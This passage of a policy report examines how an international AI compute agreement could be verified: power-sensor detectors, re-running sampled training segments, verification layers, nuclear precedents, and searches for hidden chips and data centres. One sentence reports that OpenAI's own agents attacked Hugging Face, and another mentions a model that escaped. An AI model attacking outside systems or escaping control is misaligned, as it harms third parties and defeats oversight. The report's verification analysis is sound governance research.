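*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) noted in April that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, so these figures are new, and they come mostly from simulations and single chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of work by a very small language model. He fitted the detector only to recordings of permitted work, so it would flag anything different. It caught all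 188 episodes of training mixed in with permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

One alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. But if 10,000 chips each had a detector that performed like this one, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm.

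Kimpson also found that the detector's reliability depends on the recordings it is based on. When he left a permitted activity out of the recordings, the detector raised alarms almost constantly during that activity, so inspectors would at least notice the mistake. When he included some training in the recordings, as a dishonest operator might, the detector could miss hidden training while raising no alarms on permitted work. Inspectors can test for this by running some training themselves and checking whether the detector flags it, but that test exposed only some of the failures.

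### Re-running samples of the work

Compute accounting can show that work is missing from the record, but a developer could also fill the record with work that it never did. To check for this, inspectors take an intermediate copy of the model, train it on the data that the developer says came next, and see whether the result matches the next copy. They can check a random sample of segments of the training run instead of the whole run.

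If 1% of the segments are false, re-running 300 randomly chosen segments has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one, because the chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The size of the training run does not affect this, provided it has many more than 300 segments. Inspectors need more samples when a smaller share is false. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that detecting false entries with 96% probability takes 3,200 samples when 0.1% of records are false.

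If the developer divided its run into 100,000 segments, 300 of them would be 0.3% of the work. Inspectors could re-run them on 300 similar chips in about nine days, which is affordable for an agreement that covers runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The 95% figure depends on some assumptions that a hostile developer would attack:

- The developer must commit to its records before it learns which segments the inspectors have chosen, and the choice must be truly random.
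- Re-running a false segment must always expose it. If it did so only half the time, 300 samples would give a 78% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%.
- Re-running a genuine segment must never make it look false. If that happened 1% of the time, an honest developer would fail about three of its 300 checks.

When inspectors re-run a developer's reported computation, the results may not match exactly even if the report is honest, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding. Inspectors therefore have to allow some difference, but a wider allowance makes cheating easier. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake results that pass, and that inspectors would need further tests to catch this. How to design those tests is still a research problem.

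Sampling also can't find work that was left out of the record. A developer that wants to hide a training run on declared chips has to either omit it, which creates a gap in the accounts, or disguise it as other work, which creates false segments. Inspectors therefore need to look for gaps as well as sample segments.

Cankaya and colleagues propose giving inspectors a second record that the developer doesn't write. Devices on every cable between the data centre and the outside world would calculate hashes of the traffic. Inspectors could later pick a hash, require the developer to produce the original data in a secure facility, and replay it there. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The system would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the building, but would not directly prevent the work. It also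 assumes that inspectors watch the building well enough to know there are no other cables.

This device is still a design, but there is some practical work on the rest of the procedure. The engineering firm Amodo reports in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that it is building a pilot system to re-run work, with network taps on a rack of H200 chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* sketches a complete system that rival states could add to existing data centres. It is a working draft, and Cankaya asks specialists to point out any errors. A designer should assume that this part of the mechanism is at the early prototype stage.

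### Testing the model that comes out

A developer could defeat capability tests by submitting a harmless model in place of the one it trained. Inspectors can compare hashes to confirm that they are testing the final weights from the training run they sampled. To check the model that the public uses, they can test whether the declared weights reproduce a sample of its recorded answers.

During the test, the developer doesn't want anyone to copy its weights, and the inspectors don't want the developer to see the questions, since it could train its next model to answer them harmlessly. A chip feature called confidential computing is meant to protect both. Each side encrypts its data, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have approved and releases only the result. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions to be available soon but doubt that existing chips are secure enough against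 a well-resourced state. They are also pessimistic about whether tests can establish the properties that matter most, a problem that better security would not solve.

### Keeping the developer's secrets

Developers and governments have good reason to worry that inspectors will spy. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An AI company under inspection would admit people from a rival country to buildings that hold its most valuable property.

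Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre used only to check declarations. Each developer would send it encrypted files matching the hashes it had already handed over. Inspectors would run their programs on those files, and neither side could see the other's material.

Baker and colleagues describe how two parties that distrust each other might share such a building. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so they know the results are genuine. The developer controls the outer room, searches people as they leave, and blocks radio signals, so it knows nothing else gets out. If the only output is pass or fail, there is very little to steal. The arrangement becomes less secure when a result is ambiguous and human inspectors want to look further, because each additional answer reveals a little more information.

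According to Lawfare, both sides can inspect a program in full and confirm that it transmits only what the check requires, which is impossible with a human inspector's memory. The British AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated how such mutual code inspection could work for AI.

Sensors and network taps raise the same fear, since an inspector could hide a microphone or a kill switch in one. Baker and colleagues suggest that every party use the same simple, published designs, take apart randomly chosen devices, and keep the devices off the internet. The design by Cankaya and colleagues uses a passive splitter to send the same beam of light to both sides, so the developer can see exactly what the inspectors receive.

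These precautions answer most of the objection about trade secrets in principle. But nobody has built the neutral data centre, and it would be an exceptionally valuable target because it would process every major developer's secrets. A government would probably want to see it withstand years of attempted break-ins before sending its best models there. Until then, inspectors could count chips and read meters without seeing any code or weights, and leave re-running for later.

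### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. Each is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

| Layer | How it works | How ready it is | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | The chip signs a record of the work it did | Versions are on sale but probably not secure enough | Trusted designers and factories, and perhaps new chips |
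| Network taps | Separate devices log data passing between chips or servers | Designs and early pilots | Redesigned equipment for full coverage, and readable data |
| Analog sensors | Meters measure power or heat, and trusted chips re-run samples | Simulations and small experiments | Knowing how much energy the declared work needs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start quickly | How many people know, and how loyal they are |
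| Staff interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start quickly | How well accomplices lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepts and hacking | In use already | A few states with strong agencies |

A chip's own record would be the most informative, because with the other layers inspectors have to infer from outside what the chip did. But security features on chips have a poor track record. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's in 2020, despite its high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors avoid this problem because inspectors can add them to existing chips. That would still be a large project, since precise results might require a device for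 every chip, or millions in total. One device per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

Some proposals go further and have the chip or server block forbidden work. This would make enforcement almost automatic, but it would also give whoever controls the mechanism the power to switch off another country's AI industry. Requiring several parties to approve any shutdown would reduce that danger. A licence system in which inspectors see every licence but can't refuse one seems more likely to attract governments that don't trust each other. Baker and colleagues limit their whole scheme to very large projects, partly so that governments can't use it to watch ordinary computer users.

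The three layers that rely on people could start sooner. In a whistleblower programme, employees could see parts of what their employer had declared, so they would recognise a lie. They would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. There are many potential witnesses now. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. The number may fall as AI systems take over more of the work, and a state could restrict a secret project to a few people it trusts.

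If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance of catching it, but the layers would not be independent. A state security service that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach staff for interviews and hunt for foreign agents, so the three personnel layers could easily fail together. The three technical layers are not ready, so for now inspectors would have to rely mainly on the personnel layers.

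Extra layers of checks also help only if they cover the method a cheat would use. Suppose inspectors catch 95% of false entries in the record, 80% of unrecorded work on declared chips, and 20% of undeclared sites. A developer that wants to cheat and knows these rates will build an undeclared site, with a 20% chance of getting caught.

Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative technology, and some with existing hardware. They think rules on what data centres compute can't be verified today, but could be within a few years if governments made a serious effort. They think engineers could design, build and install some off-chip equipment in as little as several months, whereas new chip features would take years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips. They also conclude that detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons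 will remain very hard to verify, and that research and policy changes now would make later agreements cheaper to check.

Their optimism deserves some weight, because they reached it while assuming that developers could spread training across many small sites and that the compute needed would fall quickly. But it depends on political will, and most of the equipment they describe did not exist when they wrote. Scher and Thiergart, who also found that most methods were not ready, point out that access can often substitute for technology. For example, an inspector who can walk around a data centre and read its logs may not need a tamper-proof chip.

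### What nuclear and chemical inspectors already do

The IAEA's routine work is quite similar to compute accounting. The operator of a nuclear plant lists its material, inspectors measure what is there, and the agency compares the two. But measurement error can hide missing material. At a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times what the agency treats as enough for a bomb. The agency therefore supplements the accounts with cameras and seals.

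Plutonium is easier to check than computation in one respect, because an inspector who doubts last month's figure can weigh the material again. A chip keeps no trace of last month's calculations unless someone recorded them, so AI inspectors would need measurements taken at the time. This makes continuous monitoring more important than visits.

In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari looked for patterns in Uppsala University's data on 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution 47% of the time, about ten times the rate in two-party treaties. Institutional inspectors also used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often.

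The data don't show which of the states' choices worked, but they suggest a plausible sequence for AI. An initial agreement between the United States and China could rely on mutual inspection, as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty did. Under that treaty, about thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it. As other countries joined an AI agreement, mutual inspection would become unmanageable, and a permanent inspectorate would make more sense.

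Andersson Sundén and colleagues would model that inspectorate on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), because it is used to dealing with private industry. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declare plants that make or use certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some of them to check that the declarations are accurate. The Convention includes rules for protecting confidential information, and the American chemical industry supported joining it in 1997, despite having plenty of trade secrets. (It had another motive, since the Convention restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it.)

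The scale of these organisations is encouraging. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out roughly 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. An AI agreement that covered only the largest data centres would have fewer sites to visit. But its inspectorate would struggle to hire, because inspectors at the two agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. Borrowing staff from the companies would save money but create a conflict of interest. Inspection procedures would also go out of date much faster for AI than for chemical weapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a model is dangerous, which is harder than finding out whether a container holds sarin.

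Krawec examined 24 of the IAEA's tools and discusses three in detail. She rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible because researchers could build one without anyone's permission. The IAEA's version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and its analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries. She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating and compulsory hardware inventories a low one, because no organisation has the power to demand them.

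Her ratings measure how soon each tool could start. The order would be roughly reversed if they measured how well each tool catches a developer that lies. A developer decides what to report voluntarily and can keep a secret project out of the news, but it has much less control over an inventory that inspectors check on site. The IAEA compensates for the weaknesses of individual tools by comparing what states report, what its inspectors find, and what it learns from other sources. An AI inspectorate could do the same from the first day.

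### Which developers these checks reach

Careful developers gain the most from these checks, because they can prove claims that others would otherwise have to take on trust. Conditional compliers would get some of the evidence they need about their rivals. In the earlier example, a company with one rival complied only if the checks caught at least half of all cheats, and a company with five rivals complied only if they caught about 92%. Re-running samples might catch that share of false entries in a declaration. There is not yet good evidence that power readings can catch as large a share of hidden work at a real data centre, so a company with several serious competitors might remain unconvinced.

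Developers that are willing to comply but lack skill would also benefit from independent checks. With an independent record of traffic leaving the test, OpenAI might have learned sooner that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, though the record would not have stopped the attack.

Developers that look for profitable gaps in the rules would probably stop falsifying reports of large runs and instead hide smaller runs within the margin of error. The 6 × 10^24 FLOP left unexplained in the first example is enough for 60 retraining runs of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits retraining. A company with 10,000 honestly declared chips could turn a published model into something dangerous without creating a discrepancy larger than the margin of error. A meter alone would almost certainly miss this, though sampling, interviews or an informant might expose it.

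Objectors might openly declare a forbidden run, which inspectors would easily find and report to whoever has to respond. A state-backed developer could pass every check at its declared sites and train a forbidden model in an undeclared building. A group like Aum Shinrikyo would not file a declaration at all.

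## Finding developers that report nothing

Suppose a country declares 99 data centres, and inspectors visit them all and find every declaration accurate. This does not help them decide whether the country has an undeclared hundredth site, because the 99 would look the same either way. If they thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance of a hidden site, they should still think so afterwards.

To lower that figure, they have to search outside the declarations. If a search that would find a hidden site 80% of the time finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to 2.2%. If the search would succeed only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 8.2%. Honest declarations make a search easier because they account for most of the chips and buildings in a country, leaving fewer to investigate.

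### Three tasks for controlling chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks:

- keeping monitored chips from breaking the rule
- bringing newly made chips under monitoring
- finding existing chips that are hidden

They argue that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the facility needed for a violation shrinks. They define a method's "enforcement breaking point" as the compute limit, or an equivalent measure such as a number of chips, at which the method stops being effective at its task.

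Monitored chips stay manageable because inspectors already know where each one is. A lower limit adds sites to watch and raises costs, but inspectors can still cut the power to a building if all other checks fail. New chips are also manageable, since so few factories make them. A secret chip factory might become feasible if much simpler chips were enough to violate the rules, but it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied.

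People looking for hidden chips have no list to start from. As the facility a developer needs gets smaller, it gives fewer signs of its purpose, and the number of ordinary buildings that resemble it grows.

Tracking every new chip from the factory would make the search much easier, because hidden stocks could not grow and governments would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began. But any existing hidden stock would become more dangerous each year as developers needed less compute to reach a given ability. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider only specialised AI chips, so their argument does not cover a developer that uses large numbers of ordinary gaming chips.

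### How many chips are unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. These appear to be H100-equivalents, not individual chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google holds the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world's total.

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million went to Chinese customers that it did not identify individually, and about 3.4 million went to smaller companies and unknown owners.

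Untraced chips may belong to owners that operate openly. The mixed category in Epoch AI's *FAQ* includes small cloud companies, firms that buy their own hardware, government-backed projects and national laboratories. CoreWeave, one of the owners in this category, openly runs 850 megawatts of data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

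The bound is less firm than it looks because Epoch AI estimates ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and news stories rather than serial numbers. Its estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents, so the uncertainty about one owner is larger than the million chips that might be missing. An inspector also can't tell from a chip's owner which country the chip is in or what it is being used for. An inspectorate with access to manufacturers' sales records could produce much better figures.

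Koopmanschap and Barten also report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the chips, but that figure is out of date. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that by 3 December 2026 its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database began with 13 large American sites and now covers 96, so the 15% largely reflected how far Epoch AI had got in its search. Most of the remaining capacity is probably in ordinary data centres that are not yet in the database. Epoch AI mostly looks for the largest sites, and says that the many it misses below 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of capacity.

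### What each source of information can reveal

The table summarises how the main sources perform at different sizes if the developer makes no special effort to hide. It follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, which assumes about one megawatt per 1,000 H100-equivalents.

| Source | 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 1,000 (1 MW) | 100 (0.1 MW) | What it needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
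| Satellite images | Large cooling plant on a small building | Cooling units like a hospital's | Ordinary air conditioning | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same signs in finer detail | Little improvement | Little improvement | Permission to enter its airspace |
| Electricity records | Visible, but similar to some factories and cryptocurrency mines | Similar to a hotel or cold store | Similar to millions of businesses | Cooperation from power companies |
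| Sales and financial records | Large purchases, often with several witnesses | Fewer records | A purchase that a small firm could make | Little, if sellers and banks abroad cooperate |
| Whistleblowers | Many builders, engineers and suppliers | Fewer people | A handful | Freedom to report, which it may deny |
| Intelligence agencies | Possibly good | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing |

#### Satellite images

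Only one open study supports the claim that satellites can detect data centres down to about 10 megawatts. In it, Joshua Clymer tested a program for recognising data centres. The program recognised every site above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be lower. Intelligence agencies may also have better images and methods.

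False alarms could be a bigger problem than missed sites. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. But the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3% of the smaller ones is well over 100,000 buildings. An analyst could rule out many of those towers as small rooftop units, but checking the rest would take time.

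Analysts often start with a tip. Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Mississippi, searched images of one county for newly cleared land, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Even a large site can lack one of these signs. Some standard Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips get hotter.

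Images are also useful in countries that would not admit inspectors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them, along with company disclosures, to estimate that a data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts to run it. That is about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, half the rate in the table. A developer that cannot get the most efficient chips needs a larger site for the same work, and a larger site is easier to find.

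#### Electricity, sales and money

Data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike most offices and shops, so a power company can notice a 10-megawatt site. It cannot tell from the load alone that the site is used for AI, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants also run continuously. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. Electricity records are most useful when combined with images, because a building that looks ordinary may use far more power than its neighbours.

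Chip smuggling gives the best evidence on how well sales records work. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s to China in breach of American export controls, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000, though many of those allegations are unproven. The estimate relies on a guess that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

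Reselling these chips is legal in China, and many may be in ordinary commercial data centres, so they are not all hidden. But large quantities of chips can move without the manufacturer's government knowing where they went, and 660,000 would be enough for 66 sites of 10,000 each.

Comparing trade records that should match can expose some of this movement. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records and trade data, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. *Diversion and resale* says that finding past smuggling is easier than preventing new smuggling, because one arrest can reveal years of earlier deals. This would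 help inspectors looking for an existing stock of chips, although a court case can take longer than a training run.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also proposes monitoring purchases of data centre equipment. This could reveal a site whose chip deliveries went unrecorded.

#### People and intelligence agencies

A large hidden site needs builders, electricians and engineers, any of whom might report it. An electrician would need to know only whether the address was on the register, and would not need to understand AI. Parties could therefore let anyone check an address in confidence, at little cost.

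Intelligence agencies can use informants and intercepted messages without the host state's consent. They would learn less from internet traffic, because the heavy data exchange during training is between chips inside the site. Instruments that detect vibration or noise have to be close to a building, so agencies can use them to help confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Nobody outside the agencies knows how small a site they could find by combining these methods.

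A developer that tries to hide can weaken all of these signs to some extent. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if developers actively conceal them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They add that it is very uncertain how much concealment could achieve.

### What this means for the limit on training

Koopmanschap and Barten express the breaking point for satellites as the size of a facility, but most draft treaties limit the size of a training run. The two are related by

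F = N × s × T

where F is the largest run a hidden site could finish, N is the number of chips it can have without being noticeable, s is the speed of each chip, and T is how long the site lasts before somebody finds it. With 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second for a year, F is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, about 130 times less. A site with 10,000 chips could reach that limit in three days, and 100 chips in a shipping container could reach it in under ten months. Satellites could not enforce this ban, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on knowing where all the chips were.

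Satellites would be much more useful for enforcing the loosest bans, which start at 10^27 FLOP. A site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to reach that limit, so a developer trying to break the ban sooner would have to build a much larger site. However, if governments lowered the limit 3-fold a year to keep up with better training methods, in less than two years it would fall below 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which a 10,000-chip site could reach in about a year.

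How quickly searchers find the site matters as much as its size in this formula. If they could find it within a month instead of a year, the largest run it could finish would fall to about 10^25 FLOP. But the calculation assumes a single site. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training will let many data centres act as one, in which case N could be much larger than it would be for any one building.

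### How inspectors missed Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked the material Iraq had declared and found it in order. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were secretly working on enriching uranium for a bomb, both in other buildings at the complex and at sites elsewhere.

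The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. A defector described the enrichment equipment, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving it. In June, inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base while soldiers fired over their heads. Before the war, intelligence agencies had not done much better than the IAEA at finding the programme. The American target list had two nuclear sites when the bombing began, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

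The IAEA's members responded by approving the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it has to declare much more, including research, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, usually with 24 hours' notice. They can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and test it for uranium particles, which are very hard to clean up completely.

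An AI agreement could copy the first two parts. Its declarations could cover chip suppliers, large electricity contracts and makers of cooling equipment, so that a hidden site would conflict with several independent records. Inspectors could have short-notice access to any building, declared or not. However, the Protocol is voluntary. It is in force in more than 140 states, but Iran applied it only provisionally and stopped in 2021.

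Iraq also shows the risk of false alarms. In 2003, the American and British governments claimed that it had revived its weapons programmes, but after the invasion their own investigators found that it had not rebuilt its nuclear programme. Other parties will want evidence they can check before they act on a foreign agency's accusation.

### How scientists traced a banned gas to eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that damages the ozone layer, and companies once used it widely to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to end its production by 2010. No state declared new production afterwards, and the amount in the atmosphere should have kept falling at a predictable rate.

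In May 2018, a team led by Stephen Montzka, an American atmospheric scientist, reported that the fall had slowed by about half since 2012. The best explanation was that somebody was releasing an extra 13,000 tonnes a year, probably in eastern Asia. That summer, investigators from a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the gas. In 2019, a second team used readings from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions soon fell.

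This case is close to ideal for finding a violator that reports nothing. The gas mixed throughout the atmosphere, so scientists could measure the total without entering anyone's territory. They knew what the total should have been, so they could recognise an excess. Winds carried fresh emissions to instruments in neighbouring countries, which helped scientists narrow down the source.

### What AI has in place of a physical trace

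Computation releases nothing that spreads through the atmosphere as CFC-11 does. Its main by-product is heat, which nobody can distinguish from other heat a short distance away. Training also leaves no residue in an emptied server room comparable to uranium particles, and a finished model can fit on a portable drive. Searchers therefore have to look more for what training requires, such as chips, power and people, than for the training itself.

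The nearest equivalent to the global measurement of CFC-11 is a count of chips. Chipmakers know how many they have made, so a government could subtract the chips declared by owners and those destroyed from that total. A large remainder would show that chips were missing, but not where they were. Searchers would need images, electricity records and shipping documents to find them, and probably a witness to identify the developer.

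This works only if the count is accurate. Montzka's team could detect a change of 13,000 tonnes because other scientists had measured the gas carefully for decades. Nobody outside the industry has comparable records for AI chips. An error of 1% in a stock of 20.2 million would be 202,000 chips, enough for 20 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. An agreement would need manufacturers' serial numbers, including those of chips sold before it began.

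Detection was also slow in both precedents. The CFC-11 emissions had been rising for about six years when scientists reported them, and Iraq's secret programme had lasted for about a decade. Stopping the emissions late still helped the ozone layer, because the damage builds up gradually. But a hidden training run might take three months, and finding the site afterwards would not recover a model that had already escaped or that its makers had copied.

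### Whether the search is likely to succeed

Baker and colleagues found plausible ways to address every difficulty they identified in verifying an AI agreement, including hidden data centres. To find these centres, they rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, with satellite images as a supplement. But their scheme covers only projects with thousands of chips. Such projects are easier to find because they employ many people, and the larger ones are visible from above.

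*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) is more cautious about satellites and other remote methods, describing them as a valuable start but limited against a concerted attempt at concealment. It also notes that inspections require states to agree to them. Scher and Thiergart would concentrate on tracking chips rather than finding secret data centres, partly because the chip supply chain is so narrow. Koopmanschap and Barten also think detection is difficult, but they don't conclude that most research should go into it, since the other two tasks may be easier to improve.

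Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about which size of project matters. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips, the optimists are probably right, since even a determined state would struggle to hide a site that large for long. But no known method reliably finds a hidden project of 1,000 chips, so the pessimists are right if that many are enough. Better satellites would not help much, because a building that holds 1,000 chips looks like a hospital or a supermarket from outside.

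Existing chips are the weakest point in either case. Governments could start tracking new chips at the factory, but millions have already left. The best time to find those is when an agreement begins and owners with nothing to hide are declaring theirs. An inspectorate should therefore spend heavily on comparing those first declarations with past sales, a task that grows with each year an agreement is delayed.

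### Which developers a search would find

The easiest developers to find would be those that failed to report by mistake. A university might forget an old cluster, or a company might misunderstand whether it had to declare rented chips. Sales records would reveal most of these mistakes, and inspectors should expect many more mistakes than deliberate violations in the first year.

A company that hid a large site for profit would also run a considerable risk of being caught, because it would need lenders, suppliers, staff and eventually customers, any of whom might have a reason to report it. If it hid only a few hundred chips, it would probably escape detection unless an employee reported it. Most objectors to the rules would not try to hide.

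Secretive states are the most important developers to find in this step, and the chance of finding one would depend on the size of its project. Other governments would have a good chance of finding 100,000 chips in time, a fair chance with 10,000, and a poor chance with 1,000. A conditional complier with one rival needs checks that catch at least half of all cheats, so a search might reassure it about very large projects but not about small ones.

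Groups that intend mass harm would rarely have a facility that stands out. Sixteen chips would fit in two servers in an ordinary office. At the speed assumed above, the chips could retrain a published model beyond the MIRI draft's limit in about six months, or about ten weeks with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Police might learn of such a group from a supplier or a former member, as with any other plot, but satellites and electricity records would not reveal it.

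## Dealing with countries that stay outside the agreement

A party that hides a data centre has broken a promise, and the other parties can demand to inspect the building. A country that never joined doesn't have to declare its data centres and can refuse to admit inspectors. Other governments can try to persuade that country to join, or they can make it harder for anyone there to build a dangerous model. Both are easier if the right countries have already joined.

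### Which countries have to join first

The United States and China come first because they have the leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

A few other countries matter because the chips depend on them, whether or not they have a leading developer of their own.

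| Country | What it contributes | Signed the leaders' call of September 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Leading developers, most chip design, some memory (Micron) | No |
| China | The closest rival developers and a growing chip industry | No |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of nearly all advanced AI chips (TSMC) | No |
| South Korea | Most of the specialised memory (SK Hynix and Samsung) | No |
| Netherlands | The most advanced lithography machines (ASML) | Yes |
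| Japan | Manufacturing equipment and chemicals | No |

China regards Taiwan as a province and would not sign a treaty that treated it as a state, yet an agreement that left out TSMC's factories would be nearly useless. Two international organizations already work around this problem. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and the IAEA inspects its nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a member.

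The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds any country that already holds a very large number of advanced chips, since it could train a forbidden model without buying anything more. Most of these countries depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, so those two governments could probably bring them in together. Either government would find this much harder alone, because a reluctant country could turn to the other.

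### Where governments stood in late 2026

No government has joined a binding agreement of this kind, but several groups have started to form. The largest backs the leaders' call of 21 September, which does not yet commit its signatories to anything. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Britain, France and India were not on the list, though the call remained open for others to endorse.

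China has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which began in Shanghai in July 2026. When Premier Li Qiang proposed it a year earlier, he emphasised sharing AI with developing countries and warned that a few countries and companies might otherwise keep it for themselves.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold talks on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. Their first dialogue on AI safety was expected around the time Trump and Xi Jinping met on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen. Three days before that meeting, Washington announced new limits on China's access to chips. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the disagreement might affect the talks.

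The next large gathering is the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). It is unlikely to produce limits on AI. As host, the United States has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks, and NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) describes an agenda that includes deregulation and cheap energy and treats AI mainly as a field for innovation.

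Most of the countries that have asked for verification have neither the developers nor the chips. The Netherlands is the main exception, but even its control over ASML is incomplete, because the light source in ASML's most advanced machines comes from a plant in San Diego.

### What an outside country can do to an agreement

The obvious danger is that a developer in a country outside the agreement builds the forbidden model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists several less obvious dangers, some of which can arise even if the outside country intends no harm.

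Someone has to monitor every country outside the agreement, including those with no interest in AI. The burden is heaviest at the beginning, when there are many countries to monitor and few to share the work, and this discourages small countries without large intelligence services from joining early.

A party can also move forbidden work to a non-party, and researchers can move there themselves. Few people know how to advance the most capable models, so even a handful of them could greatly help a weak programme. The countries they left would lose expertise and have a reason to distrust the agreement.

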